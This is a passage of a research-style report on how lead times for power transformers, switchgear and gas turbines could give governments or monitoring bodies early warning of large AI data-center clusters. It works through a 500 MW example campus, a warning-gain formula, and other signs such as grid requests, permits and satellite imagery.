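# Equipment Lead Times as Early Warning of Large AI Clusters

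## What must be ordered before a large AI cluster can run?

An AI cluster is a large group of specialized computer chips that work together to train or run AI models. The biggest clusters fill several buildings on one campus and draw as much electricity as a city. Before that electricity can reach the chips, the owner or the local utility has to buy transformers, switchgear and often gas turbines, some of which now take two years or more to arrive. Anyone who could see the orders might learn of a cluster before construction began.

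### Size in megawatts

Developers and analysts usually give the size of a cluster in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). Chip counts are hard to compare over time because each generation of chips does more work than the last, and power limits where a cluster can be built. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, estimates that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs about 1 GW, roughly as much as Seattle. The demand is also very concentrated. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

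Some published power figures count only the computers, while others count the whole site. A campus that draws 500 MW in total might deliver 400 MW to its racks and use the rest for cooling and losses. At 100 kW and 72 chips per rack, 400 MW is enough for 4,000 racks, or 288,000 chips. Real racks draw more than 100 kW, so the actual numbers would be somewhat lower. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the average American household at about 1.2 kW, so the campus would use as much electricity as about 400,000 homes.

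### From the power plant to the chips

A power plant's generator produces electricity at a fairly low voltage. A generator step-up transformer raises it to transmission voltage, which is 115 to 765 kilovolts (kV) in the United States, to reduce the current and therefore the heat lost in the wires. For the same power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current, and because the heat lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, the loss falls by a factor of a hundred. Carrying 500 MW takes about 840 amperes in each of a line's three wires at 345 kV, but would take about 600,000 at 480 volts, a common supply voltage inside large American buildings. Engineers therefore keep the voltage high until the power is close to the load, then lower it in stages.

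The line enters a substation at the edge of the campus, where it first passes through high-voltage circuit breakers. These can cut off the very large current of a short circuit within a fraction of a second, and they let crews isolate one part of the substation while the rest runs. Power transformers then lower the voltage to perhaps 34.5 kV. Transformers are usually rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are close to megawatts for this kind of load. The US Department of Energy (DOE) classed transformers of 100 MVA or more as large in its 2014 study *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid*, but noted that the industry has no single definition. The 500 MW campus might use five 150 MVA transformers, so that four can carry the whole load if one fails.

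Medium-voltage switchgear comes next. These rows of metal cabinets hold breakers, switches and protective relays, which split the power among the buildings and disconnect a faulty cable before the fault can spread. Smaller transformers beside each building make the last large reduction in voltage. Some of the power then goes to the racks, and some to the pumps and chillers that remove their heat. Fans are not enough at these power densities, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which the chillers cool outdoors.

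The campus also needs backup power. Batteries typically cover the first moments of an outage, and then diesel generators take over. Plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators, according to Epoch AI.

Many developers add their own power plants. The Abilene campus, for example, starts with gas generation on site and connects to the grid to grow further. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, a summer 2026 report in the trade magazine POWER, describes a purchase close in size to the 500 MW example. The developer Pacifico Energy ordered eight 78 MW gas turbines, 624 MW in all, for a data center project in Texas. With eight such turbines, the 500 MW campus could lose one and still have 546 MW. Large generators normally need step-up transformers and breakers too, so the campus would still have to order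 those.

The cluster cannot run if any part of this chain is missing. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a study of grid equipment. The study's lead author, Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, said that without transformers, a developer can finish a data center and still have no way to connect it.

### Why large transformers and turbines are slow to make

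Each large transformer has to fit one customer's voltages, capacity and site, so a cluster's owner cannot buy one from a catalog. ARPA-E (2026), the DOE's agency for energy research, estimates that manufacturers build about 1.3 large transformers per design. According to the DOE, buyers therefore vet possible manufacturers before inviting bids. The winner then has to secure copper for the windings and a special grade of electrical steel for the core. These two materials make up more than half of the transformer's cost.

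Slides from the manufacturer Prolec GE Waukesha (2024) describe how a transformer is built. Workers wind the coils, cut and stack thin sheets of steel to form the core, and fit the coils onto it. They then dry the assembly, seal it in its tank and test it. Much of this is done by hand because factories often build only one or two units of each design, according to *Core-Form Transformer Manufacturing Process*, a course outline from the testing company Doble Engineering. The paper and pressboard that insulate the windings hold 8 to 10% of their weight in water at ordinary temperatures, according to the manufacturer Virginia Transformer, and this water weakens the insulation and shortens its life. To remove it, the factory puts the entire core and its coils into a chamber and drives the water out with hot vapor.

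The transformer must then be moved. DOE gave weights of roughly 100 to 400 tons, and the heaviest units reach 450 metric tons, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), an interview with the head of the manufacturer Hitachi Energy. Such heavy loads need special transport, which DOE listed among the causes of delay.

The main delays for gas turbines come earlier in the supply chain, in casting and forging parts. The blades in the hottest section must survive gas hot enough to soften ordinary metal, so specialist foundries cast each one as a single crystal of a costly alloy. Rotors need very large forgings. Instrumental's *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out* quotes staff of the manufacturer Siemens Energy, who called large castings and forgings the tightest bottleneck and blamed the small number of suppliers.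 Instrumental sells software to manufacturers and so has some interest in this account, but the energy research firm BloombergNEF also places the limits before final assembly. In August 2026, however, Siemens Energy's chief executive reported substantial progress on both castings and forgings. Skilled labor is another constraint. Turbomachinery International's *Myth* (2025) recounts that the industry lost many experienced workers in its lean years and that their replacements need years of training.

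### Making time and queue time

Waits for large transformers have grown to two or three years mostly because orders now spend longer in the manufacturer's queue before a place in the factory comes free. Winding, drying and testing take about as long as they did a decade ago. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) gives 7 to 14 months as the usual range before the pandemic. An industry firm that POWER quoted gave 30 to 60 weeks, with the shorter times for proven designs that a customer had ordered regularly. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, gives waits of two to four years, up from months as recently as 2020.

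The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found an average lead time of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, as POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reported. If 30 to 60 weeks of that goes to design, materials and manufacture, the remaining 68 to 98 weeks, roughly half to three quarters of the total, is waiting. This split is approximate because the older figures must have included some queue of their own, and some of today's waiting takes place at the suppliers of steel and components rather than at the transformer factory.

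One seller's claim fits the estimate. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told POWER magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the first engineering drawings, and that talk of a shortage was exaggerated. He profits if buyers believe him, and POWER found the claim hard to validate. Still, 12 to 14 months is close to the upper end of the old range, and about what one would expect from a factory with an open production slot.

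Turbines show the same split between time in the queue and time in production. The American manufacturer GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract in mid-2026 and was building about 20 GW a year. The backlog is nearly six years of work at that pace, though the company plans to speed up, and a single turbine takes less time than that to build.

A buyer can shorten the queue by paying more, taking over another customer's place or, in some countries, having the government put the order first. The time needed to make the equipment is much harder to shorten, a difference that matters to an observer who hopes to learn from orders.

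### The basic terms, applied to one campus

The *lead time* of a piece of equipment runs from placing the order to receiving the equipment. A *firm order* is a binding purchase of specified equipment. *Build time* runs from the first work on the site until the cluster operates at a stated power. The definition includes a stated power because large campuses open in stages. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) defines *time to power* as the time from the developer's first request for a grid connection to the date when the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts. This period includes the utility's studies, permits, construction and equipment purchases, so some of the transformers that a cluster depends on appear in the utility's orders rather than the developer's.

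Here is an invented but plausible calendar for the 500 MW campus. It uses the average transformer lead time of 128 weeks and Lovely's figure of four years for the average wait for power in the United States.

| Date | Event | Term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The developer asks the utility for 500 MW | Time to power begins |
| January 2028 | The buyer signs for five large transformers | Firm order; lead time begins |
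| January 2029 | Crews start work on the site | Build time begins |
| June 2030 | The transformers arrive | Lead time ends, after 128 weeks |
| January 2031 | The utility delivers 500 MW and the whole cluster runs | Time to power ends, after four years; build time ends, after two |

In this calendar, the buyer places the transformer order a year before there is any work on the site to photograph. If the lead time were shorter or construction slower, the buyer could place the order after breaking ground.

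Turbine factories are full for years ahead, so manufacturers sell *slot reservations*, which let a customer pay for a place in the production schedule and commit to the machine later. The *backlog* is the equipment that customers have ordered but not yet received, and some companies report reservations alongside it. GE Vernova's 116 GW consisted of 53 GW of firm backlog and 63 GW of reservations. In the same quarter, the company converted 10 GW of reservations into firm orders and shipped 3 GW (Turbomachinery International, 2026). A conversion adds no new project, so an observer who counted the reservation one year and the firm order the next would count the same power plant twice.

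GE Vernova estimates that a heavy-duty gas turbine, the large type built for power stations, may need another 18 months of site work after it ships, while a turbine derived from an aircraft engine takes about six months to bring into service. If the 500 MW campus used heavy-duty turbines, they would have to ship by about July 2029 to be running in January 2031.

### Who would want the warning

A government watching a rival's AI program is the obvious user of early warning. A large campus is hard to hide once it exists. Epoch AI tracks sites through satellite images and permits in its public database, *AI data centers*, and has published an estimate of the computing capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. But the largest campuses now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a government that learns of one when construction begins has at most that long to negotiate,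 restrict chip exports or expand its own program.

The other customer would be a monitoring body that does not exist yet. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would require owners to report their clusters to such a body. Parshall divides its work into checking that declared chips do only what their owners have declared, and checking that the declarations are complete. The second task means searching for *undeclared clusters*, those that an owner should have reported under an agreement or law but did not.

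Time matters in that search because a finished training run cannot be undone. Parshall's target of about two years comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting, T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. A run longer than T loses to one that starts later with better chips and methods. If an agreement slowed growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, respectively, the logarithmic rates would add up to about 0.49, and T would be about 740 days. A monitor that took longer than this to find a cluster could arrive after the run was over.

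Equipment orders can give early warning only of large clusters. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let owners keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips without registration. Parshall estimates that 16 of these chips draw about 26 kW with cooling, little enough for an ordinary commercial connection. The 500 MW campus draws some 19,000 times as much and needs large transformers.

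## How long are the waits at the end of 2026?

The 128-week wait in the campus calendar is an average from the spring of 2025 for one kind of equipment in one country. Other figures for large transformers range from about one to four years, and dates for new gas turbines range from 2029 to 2033. Much of the spread comes from people measuring different things.

Many of the figures cited for American grid equipment come from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a slide deck the consultancy published with the trade association American Clean Power. Rystad Energy, a Norwegian research firm that follows several regions, gave newer figures in its *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) in May 2026. Another estimate from that month is by analysts at the consultancy PwC, which the solar industry publication pv magazine took from a Reuters Events report. The best evidence for turbines is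 what manufacturers tell their investors. GE Vernova (2026) described its delivery schedule on a July earnings call, and Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, covered Siemens Energy's August results for the news site Utility Dive.

Here are the waits item by item.

| Equipment | Wait | Date and region | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
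| Power transformers | 128 weeks (about 2.5 years) | April to June 2025, US | Survey average | Wood Mackenzie |
| Power transformers | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | May 2026, several regions | Lower limits | Rystad Energy |
| High-capacity transformers | As long as 4 years | May 2026, US | Longest case, from PwC | pv magazine |
| Generator step-up transformers | 143 weeks (about 2.75 years) | April to June 2025, US | Survey average | Wood Mackenzie |
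| High-voltage breakers | No average; demand 20% above supply | 2025, US | Estimate of shortage | Wood Mackenzie |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | April to June 2025, US | Survey average | Wood Mackenzie |
| Distribution transformers, three-phase | 46 weeks | April to June 2025, US | Survey average | Wood Mackenzie |
| Distribution transformers, single-phase | 24 weeks | April to June 2025, US | Survey average | Wood Mackenzie |
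| Heavy-duty gas turbines, GE Vernova | Mostly sold out through 2030 by the end of 2026 | July 2026, worldwide | Maker's forecast | GE Vernova |
| Gas turbines, Siemens Energy | 3 years or more | August 2026, worldwide | Maker's quote | Penrod |
| Aircraft-derived gas turbines, GE Vernova | Perhaps 2 years less than heavy-duty | July 2026, worldwide | Chief executive's example | GE Vernova |

Wood Mackenzie's chart shows a wait of 143.4 weeks for step-up transformers, which POWER and others report as 144. The distribution transformers in the survey are pad-mounted units, which sit in a steel cabinet on a concrete base. The relevant figure for a campus is the 46-week wait for three-phase units, which feed large buildings such as data halls, because single-phase units mostly feed houses.

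### Equipment without a clear figure

Wood Mackenzie's chart of lead times omits high-voltage breakers, but the firm's shortage estimates allow a rough guess at the wait. It estimated that American demand in 2025, including the order backlog, exceeded supply by 100% for step-up transformers, 39% for power transformers, 20% for breakers, 13% for three-phase distribution transformers and 8% for single-phase ones. The transformers' waits fall in the same order as their shortages. If breakers followed the same pattern, their average wait would be between 46 and 128 weeks. That range is too wide to be of much use, and breakers for the highest voltages could well take longer than the average. One heading in the slides also labels breakers and switchgear as in surplus, though the charts and text under it show a deficit.

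The 44-week figure for switchgear pools equipment of different sizes. Elsewhere in the slides, Wood Mackenzie classes switchgear from 1 to 15 kV as medium-voltage and from 16 to 75 kV as high-voltage. The 34.5 kV cabinets on the 500 MW campus are therefore high-voltage, where the shortage was 36%, compared with 15% for medium-voltage, so the campus might wait longer than 44 weeks. The 345 kV breakers at its substation are above both ranges.

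GE Vernova has a backlog of about $5 billion for air-insulated switchgear, a common type that uses air to separate the live parts, and expects it to support growing revenue for several years. A new buyer would not necessarily wait that long, because customers can order in bulk for delivery over several years. The company also plans to ship about 10,500 units in 2026, up from about 9,000 in 2025.

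Wood Mackenzie's survey covers grid equipment, not engines, backup generators or chillers. Small generating machines are hard to track even for people in the business. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told analysts that the company had a sound view of the industry's heavy-duty turbine capacity for the next six years, but he was less sure how much capacity makers of much smaller machines would add.

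### Why the transformer figures differ

One reason is that Wood Mackenzie's averages describe the market of mid-2025, about a year and a half ago, and they can change quickly. In the quarter leading up to the 128-week figure, the average for power transformers fell from 138 weeks to 128, while the average for three-phase distribution units rose from 30 weeks to 46. Wood Mackenzie also expected new American tariffs to lengthen waits while supply chains adjusted.

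At the average wait of 128 weeks, a transformer ordered in mid-May 2025 would arrive at the end of October 2027, so nobody can yet know whether such orders will arrive on time. An average published in September 2025 must therefore rest either on manufacturers' quotes for new orders or on deliveries of units ordered around the end of 2022. Buyers decide when to order based on the wait they expect, which quotes show, whereas deliveries show how long the queue was some years ago.

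The figures also summarize the market in different ways: Wood Mackenzie gives an average, Rystad gives lower limits, and PwC gives the longest case. An invented example shows how all of them can be right. Suppose ten American buyers order power transformers in the same month. Six want smaller units and wait 22 months, three wait 38 months, and the buyer of the biggest unit waits four years. The average is 29.4 months, or 128 weeks. All ten buyers wait more than 12 months, the largest units take more than 24, and the longest wait is four years.

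The figures are compatible, but Rystad's limits are loose enough to fit them whether or not waits have shortened a good deal since mid-2025. Its outlook also describes equipment in some markets as two to three years behind schedule. That is a delay against a project's plan, so it is not a lead time and should not be added to one.

Wood Mackenzie sorted its lead times by type of transformer, not by voltage or size, so its average for power transformers can mix a modest unit for a town substation with one several times as large. Rystad separates the largest units from the rest, and PwC's four years applies only to high-capacity ones. The 150 MVA transformers on the example campus are large by the DOE's definition, but manufacturers build much bigger ones. By Rystad's figures, the campus would wait more than two years if its transformers count among the largest, and more than one year if they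 don't.

The Wood Mackenzie and PwC figures are for the United States, while Rystad's outlook also covers Europe. Buyers can sometimes avoid a queue at home by ordering abroad, though tariffs raise the price for American buyers. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova booked $800 million of American transformer orders that its factories around the world will fill, which it said it could not do before it took full ownership of the manufacturer Prolec GE.

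Buyers also differ in which manufacturers they will accept. Tarver, the broker who offers delivery in 12 to 14 months, told POWER that utilities' qualification rules and approved-vendor lists exclude suppliers with room in their schedules. POWER noted that utilities have legitimate reasons for these rules, such as testing, cybersecurity and domestic-content requirements. But if Tarver is even partly right, a developer in a hurry who will accept an unfamiliar manufacturer could receive a transformer well before a utility that ordered on the same day. This would matter to an observer because the owner of an undeclared cluster might be such a buyer.

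Finally, sources measure lead times from different starting points. Wood Mackenzie counts from the manufacturer's receipt of the order. Tarver counts from the customer's approval of the first engineering drawings, which leaves out the time needed to prepare and agree on them. Some developers now pay a premium to reserve production slots before they have settled on a site, according to pv magazine. Suppose one of them reserves a slot in January 2027, specifies the transformer in a firm order in January 2028 and receives it in June 2029. The lead time is 17 months from the firm order but 29 months from the reservation.

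### Why turbine dates run from 2029 to 2033

By July 2026, GE Vernova had signed agreements for turbines as far ahead as 2031 and was discussing 2032 with customers. It expected to end the year mostly sold out through 2030, with more than half of its 2031 production slots taken. A buyer who signs in December 2026 could therefore usually expect a heavy-duty turbine to ship in 2031, four to five years later, though a few earlier slots may remain.

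The company's production plans fit these dates. It planned to ship about 10 GW in the second half of 2026 and 20 GW in 2027, then to ship at an annual rate of 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it ships 27 GW in 2029, halfway between the 2028 and 2030 figures, the total by the end of 2030 would be 111 GW, and the last of the 116 GW under contract in the middle of 2026 would ship early in 2031. At the current pace the queue would last nearly six years, so the planned expansion would shorten it by more than a year.

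Strazik told investors on October 28 that turbine orders and slot reservations had slowed, according to Martucci (2026) in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*. A slowdown does not by itself shorten the wait, because the total under contract keeps growing as long as new signings exceed shipments. GE Vernova signed 20 GW of orders and reservations in the second quarter and shipped 3 GW. Shipments are now about 5 GW a quarter, so signings would have to fall below about 5 GW a quarter for the total to shrink. The company had expected a quieter second half. In July it forecast at least 125 GW under contract at the end of the year. After 10 GW of shipments, reaching 125 GW would take about 19 GW of new signings in six months, slightly less than it signed in the second quarter alone.

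Siemens Energy's dates are somewhat earlier. In August it quoted lead times of three years or more, so a turbine ordered then would arrive in the second half of 2029 at the earliest. Its order book implies about the same wait. The company had a backlog of 69 GW at the end of June and had shipped 6 GW in the previous three months. At that rate, the backlog would take 2.9 years to clear. The backlog was also growing, because customers had ordered 15 GW in the same quarter.

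Two other statements about Siemens Energy seem to differ from this. In June, S&P Global quoted an executive who said the company was booked out until fiscal 2028 and slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. In Bloomberg's *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s* (2026), the chief financial officer described major parts of the business as sold out until 2030 and beyond. Some of the difference comes from scope, since Siemens Energy also makes transformers and other grid equipment. Slot reservations probably explain some of the rest. The company expected 90 to 100 GW of orders and reservations by the end of September 2026. At 24 GW a year, that is 3.8 to 4.2 years of work, which would fill the factories until the second half of 2030. So one can reasonably describe the order book as three years long or as full until 2030, depending on whether one counts the reservations.

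Siemens Energy's fiscal year ends in September, so its fiscal 2029 begins in October 2028. The company turns reservations into firm orders after six to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global, so a lead time measured from the firm order is shorter by that amount than one measured from the reservation.

The company's November results showed no sign of weaker demand. The total backlog, including services and grid equipment, was €164 billion. Executives did not expect the US midterm elections to slow orders from data centers, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026). The 2035 in that headline is a forecast of how long demand will last, not a delivery date.

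The wait at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the third large manufacturer, is harder to estimate from its order book. *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026) reports that the company had a backlog of 35 GW of large turbines in August and planned to double its production capacity. The backlog is about half of Siemens Energy's, but the wait would be shorter only if Mitsubishi's output were more than half of Siemens Energy's. Doubling output would halve the time needed to clear the same orders. On November 6, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026) raised its forecast of orders for the fiscal year by 346 billion yen to 8 trillion yen, but that total covers all of the group's businesses and is a poor guide to turbine deliveries.

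The date given for a turbine can mean shipment or operation. Strazik said heavy-duty units shipped in 2030 and 2031 would enter service in 2032 and 2033, once the site work is done. A report that mentions 2032 may therefore refer to a turbine that leaves the factory in 2030, or to a 2032 production slot that a customer is still negotiating.

A buyer who orders a Siemens Energy turbine in December 2026 gets it in three years, at the end of 2029, and has it running by the middle of 2031 if the site work takes 18 months. If the buyer instead takes a GE Vernova slot in 2031, the turbine starts up between the middle of 2032 and the middle of 2033. Both would be too late for the example campus. To open in January 2031, the campus needs its heavy-duty turbines to ship by July 2029, so the owner would have to order them by July 2026 even with a three-year lead time. An owner who missed that date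 would have to take over another customer's slot.

Buyers can avoid part of this delay with aircraft-derived turbines. Strazik described customers who install them first and add heavy-duty units later. In his example, the smaller machines ship 24 months before the heavy-duty ones, and they are also quicker to bring into service. If a heavy-duty turbine ships in 2031, the smaller one would ship in 2029, two to three years after an order at the end of 2026. Strazik gave the 24-month gap as an illustration, not a quoted lead time. The queue for the smaller machines is also growing. In the second quarter, GE Vernova took orders for 61 and shipped 16.

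A quoted lead time is what an ordinary buyer can expect, but a buyer with enough money may get equipment sooner. GE Vernova's equipment orders in the first half of 2026 were priced more than 20% higher than those of late 2025, and Siemens Energy's customers were still willing to pay extra for faster delivery.

### Which waits exceed two years

The wait for heavy-duty gas turbines is clearly longer than two years. The shortest recent quote is three years, from Siemens Energy. The wait for generator step-up transformers is very probably longer than two years too. It averages 143 weeks and would have to fall by 39 weeks to reach two years, but it fell by only four weeks in the last quarter surveyed.

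The evidence that power transformers still take more than two years is weaker than the popularity of the 128-week figure suggests. That average, from mid-2025, was only 24 weeks above two years and had just fallen by ten weeks in one quarter. Two or three more such quarters would have taken it below two years by the start of 2026. Rystad's statement from May 2026 does show that the largest units still took more than two years. For a mid-sized unit, a wait of one to two years is quite possible, especially if the buyer is flexible about the manufacturer.

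Aircraft-derived turbines probably take two years or a little more, going by Strazik's example, and high-voltage breakers could take more or less than two years. Waits for switchgear and distribution transformers averaged less than a year and would have to more than double to reach two, although the higher-voltage switchgear on a large campus may take longer than average. Wire and cable had the shortest wait in Wood Mackenzie's survey, at about 14 weeks.

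## How much warning would an order give?

In the campus calendar, the buyer orders the transformers three years before the cluster starts running, and crews start work on the site two years before. The usable warning is a little shorter in both cases, because an observer would hear of the order some time after it was signed and notice the site some time after work began.

The calculation needs five quantities, all in years:

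- L is the lead time of the equipment.
- I is the time needed to install and test it after delivery.
- B is the build time.
- Do is the delay before the observer learns of the order.
- Ds is the delay before the observer notices the site.

The cluster cannot run until the equipment has arrived and works, so the order gives a warning time of L + I − Do. The site gives B − Ds. The warning gain is the difference:

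Warning gain = (L + I − Do) − (B − Ds)

Suppose that I = 0.5, B = 2, Do = 0.25 and Ds = 0.2. The two delays are assumptions. A Do of three months would suit an observer who receives quarterly reports of orders, and Ds is about ten weeks. The build time of two years is within the 18 to 36 months that *From Grid to Chip* (2026) gives as typical for data centers.

A transformer with a lead time of 128 weeks, or 2.46 years, then gives 2.46 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 2.71 years of warning. The site gives 1.8 years, so the order adds 0.9 years, or about 11 months. In the calendar, the observer learns of the order around the start of April 2028 instead of noticing the site in mid-March 2029.

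Ordering a heavy-duty turbine with a five-year wait gives 5.25 years of warning, about 3.5 years more than the site gives. If the site work takes 18 months, as GE Vernova expects for these machines, both figures rise by a year. Switchgear with a 44-week wait gives only 1.1 years of warning, 0.7 years less than the site. Its buyer can order it as late as eight months after crews break ground, when the observer has already seen the site. With these values, the break-even lead time is about 1.55 years.

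Each month of delay in learning of an order reduces the gain in warning time by a month. An observer who learns of the transformer order more than 14 months after the signing would get earlier warning by watching for activity at the site.

The formula gives the minimum warning from an order, unless the cluster can start without the equipment, as many can. A cautious buyer may give more warning by ordering early and storing the equipment in a yard.

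### How build times change the gain

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the campuses it tracked took 1 to 3.6 years to reach 1 GW from the start of construction. The table uses both ends of that range and keeps the other values unchanged.

| Equipment | Lead time | Warning from the order | Gain if B = 1 | Gain if B = 2 | Gain if B = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
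| Heavy-duty gas turbine | 5.00 | 5.25 | 4.45 | 3.45 | 1.85 |
| Power transformer | 2.46 | 2.71 | 1.91 | 0.91 | −0.69 |
| Switchgear | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.30 | −0.70 | −2.30 |

Faster construction makes orders more valuable as a warning because it shortens the time an observer can watch the site but not the wait for transformers. If a campus takes a year less to build, crews can start a year later, and the observer loses a year of watching the site. With a build time of one year, an observer who relies on the site alone gets less than ten months of warning, while the transformer order still gives 2.7 years. With a build time of 3.6 years, the owner can break ground first and order the transformers about eight months later.

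Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible clearing of land or from local permits. It dates first operation from documents or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place. Without that evidence, it assumes a building starts up 150 days after its roof is complete. The last milestone is the earliest evidence that the whole campus can draw 1 GW. Epoch often has to estimate this capacity from the number and type of cooling units.

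These dates are approximate. Low-resolution satellite images come about every three days, though clouds can hide the ground, so the start date is probably accurate to within a few weeks. The date for 1 GW is less certain, because a campus may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time a new permit or image shows that it has passed the mark. The cooling estimates add to the uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about four in five of its estimates of computing power demand should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

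The range also included forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, and Epoch expected five sites to pass 1 GW between January and July 2026. The Epoch AI database now lists the power of the computers alone and puts a site's total power 20 to 50% higher. On that basis, Amazon's New Carlisle campus (1,037 MW of computers) and Colossus 2 (946 MW) have passed 1 GW, and Abilene (824 MW) is at or just over 1 GW. Microsoft's Fayetteville site and Meta's Prometheus seem to have missed their forecast dates, because no other site on the list has more than 636 MW of computers, or about 950 MW in total. Build times are therefore probably somewhat longer than the 2025 range implied.

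Builders do seem to be speeding up, though. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects that were due to open in 2025, which the company monitored weekly by satellite. The median project came online five months sooner than older data would have predicted, and large campuses took no longer than small ones. Cutting five months from the build time adds five months to the gain from any order. SynMax sells this monitoring, and its result applies only to projects that broke ground.

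In 2025, Epoch AI guessed that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. This is compatible with SynMax's finding if much of the extra time passes before construction, while the owner is securing power and equipment. Orders would be most useful as a warning during that period.

The result also depends on which stage of a campus the observer cares about. In the summer of 2025, SynMax's *Data Center Expansion in Focus* described a newly announced campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where satellites had not yet detected any land clearing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the start of construction in the third quarter of that year and expects the full 2 GW by the end of 2028, a build time of about 3.25 years. But in September 2026, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros reported in SemiAnalysis's *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter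 Power For Datacenters?* that the campus was about to begin operating. An observer worried about the first training run there had little more than a year of warning.

### Other early signs

The first step in the campus calendar is a request for a grid connection, in January 2027. An observer who learned of it three months later would have 3.75 years of warning, a year more than from the transformers. But developers file many requests for projects they never build. The queue of large customers at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, reached about 410 GW in April 2026, according to Lovely. All 96 AI data centers in Epoch's database, across several countries, have a combined capacity of 19.6 GW. ERCOT intends to audit hundreds of data center proposals by December 10, as Walton (2026) reported for Utility Dive.

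Requests used to be cheap, since a developer could put together a credible site, even at gigawatt scale, for a few million dollars at most, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Utilities now often demand large financial guarantees, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), so a request may become a better sign that a project is serious. Outsiders would still have trouble seeing these requests. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that data centers, unlike power plants, have no public queue to download.

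Land purchases can come even earlier, but they reveal the least. Developers often buy through holding companies with uninformative names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, an example Cleanview gives. A large piece of farmland near a power line could also suit a warehouse or a factory.

Permits contain much more detail. Cleanview found 312 pages about the Abilene campus in a Texas air-permit database, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center. Epoch uses such files to count backup generators and estimate a site's power. Holbrook and colleagues say that an air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more even in the fastest states, which gives an observer time to find the application. But applicants do not always file long before they build. The developers of Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New Mexico, applied for their air permits on November 17, 2025, and Epoch dates the start of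 construction to the same quarter.

A permit also commits its holder to very little. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas that was authorized in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. At another Texas campus, the pending permit covers 5,230 MW of generation, about seven times what the contracted gas supply could run. In future, permits may also come later in construction. The US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in May 2026 to let developers build foundations and shells before they have an air permit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Data Centers and Air Quality*. Outside the United States, an observer may find no published permits.

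Gas pipelines also leave records. In July 2026, one pipeline company applied to federal regulators for a branch line to new power plants in Louisiana that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus through the grid. It expects to open the line in February 2028, 19 months after applying. In Texas, some developers build their own pipelines and need only state approval for most of the work.

Land clearing is much harder to fake, and satellites pass over often enough to photograph it within days, but it is hard to notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, far below the 500 MW campus, but that limit applies to facilities with visible cooling equipment, which cleared land lacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where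 an image from May 3, 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. The owner announced the project on October 15, more than five months later. Until then, an analyst looking at the image had little reason to think of a data center. The study concludes that satellite images work well for following known sites but poorly for finding unknown ones.

Epoch finds most of its sites through company announcements, news and other people's databases, and estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The ten-week delay in the worked example is therefore optimistic for a site that nobody has announced. If an observer recognized the campus only after a year, when generators and chillers began to appear, watching the site would give one year of warning, and the gain from the transformer order would rise to 1.7 years.

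Equipment orders come after requests and, when lead times are long enough, before land clearing or any other work on the site. They cost far more than a request or a permit. They can also show the size of a project, since a buyer of five 150 MVA transformers plans to use several hundred megawatts. But an order may not name the site or the final user, and most orders are private.

### The quickest route to power

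xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, according to Epoch. With a build time that short, the site would give about seven weeks of warning, and the formula would credit a transformer order with a gain of 2.6 years. But a company that builds in four months has no intention of waiting two more years for a transformer. In July 2024 the site had an existing substation of just 8 MW, and the local utility was planning one of 150 MW. xAI brought in gas turbines, and an aerial photograph from the following spring showed 35 of them.

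The formula gives the warning for a particular piece of equipment. A government or monitoring body also needs to know how much warning it can count on no matter what the builder chooses. Calculating this assured warning takes two steps, because a builder can choose among several routes to power, and each route involves several waits.

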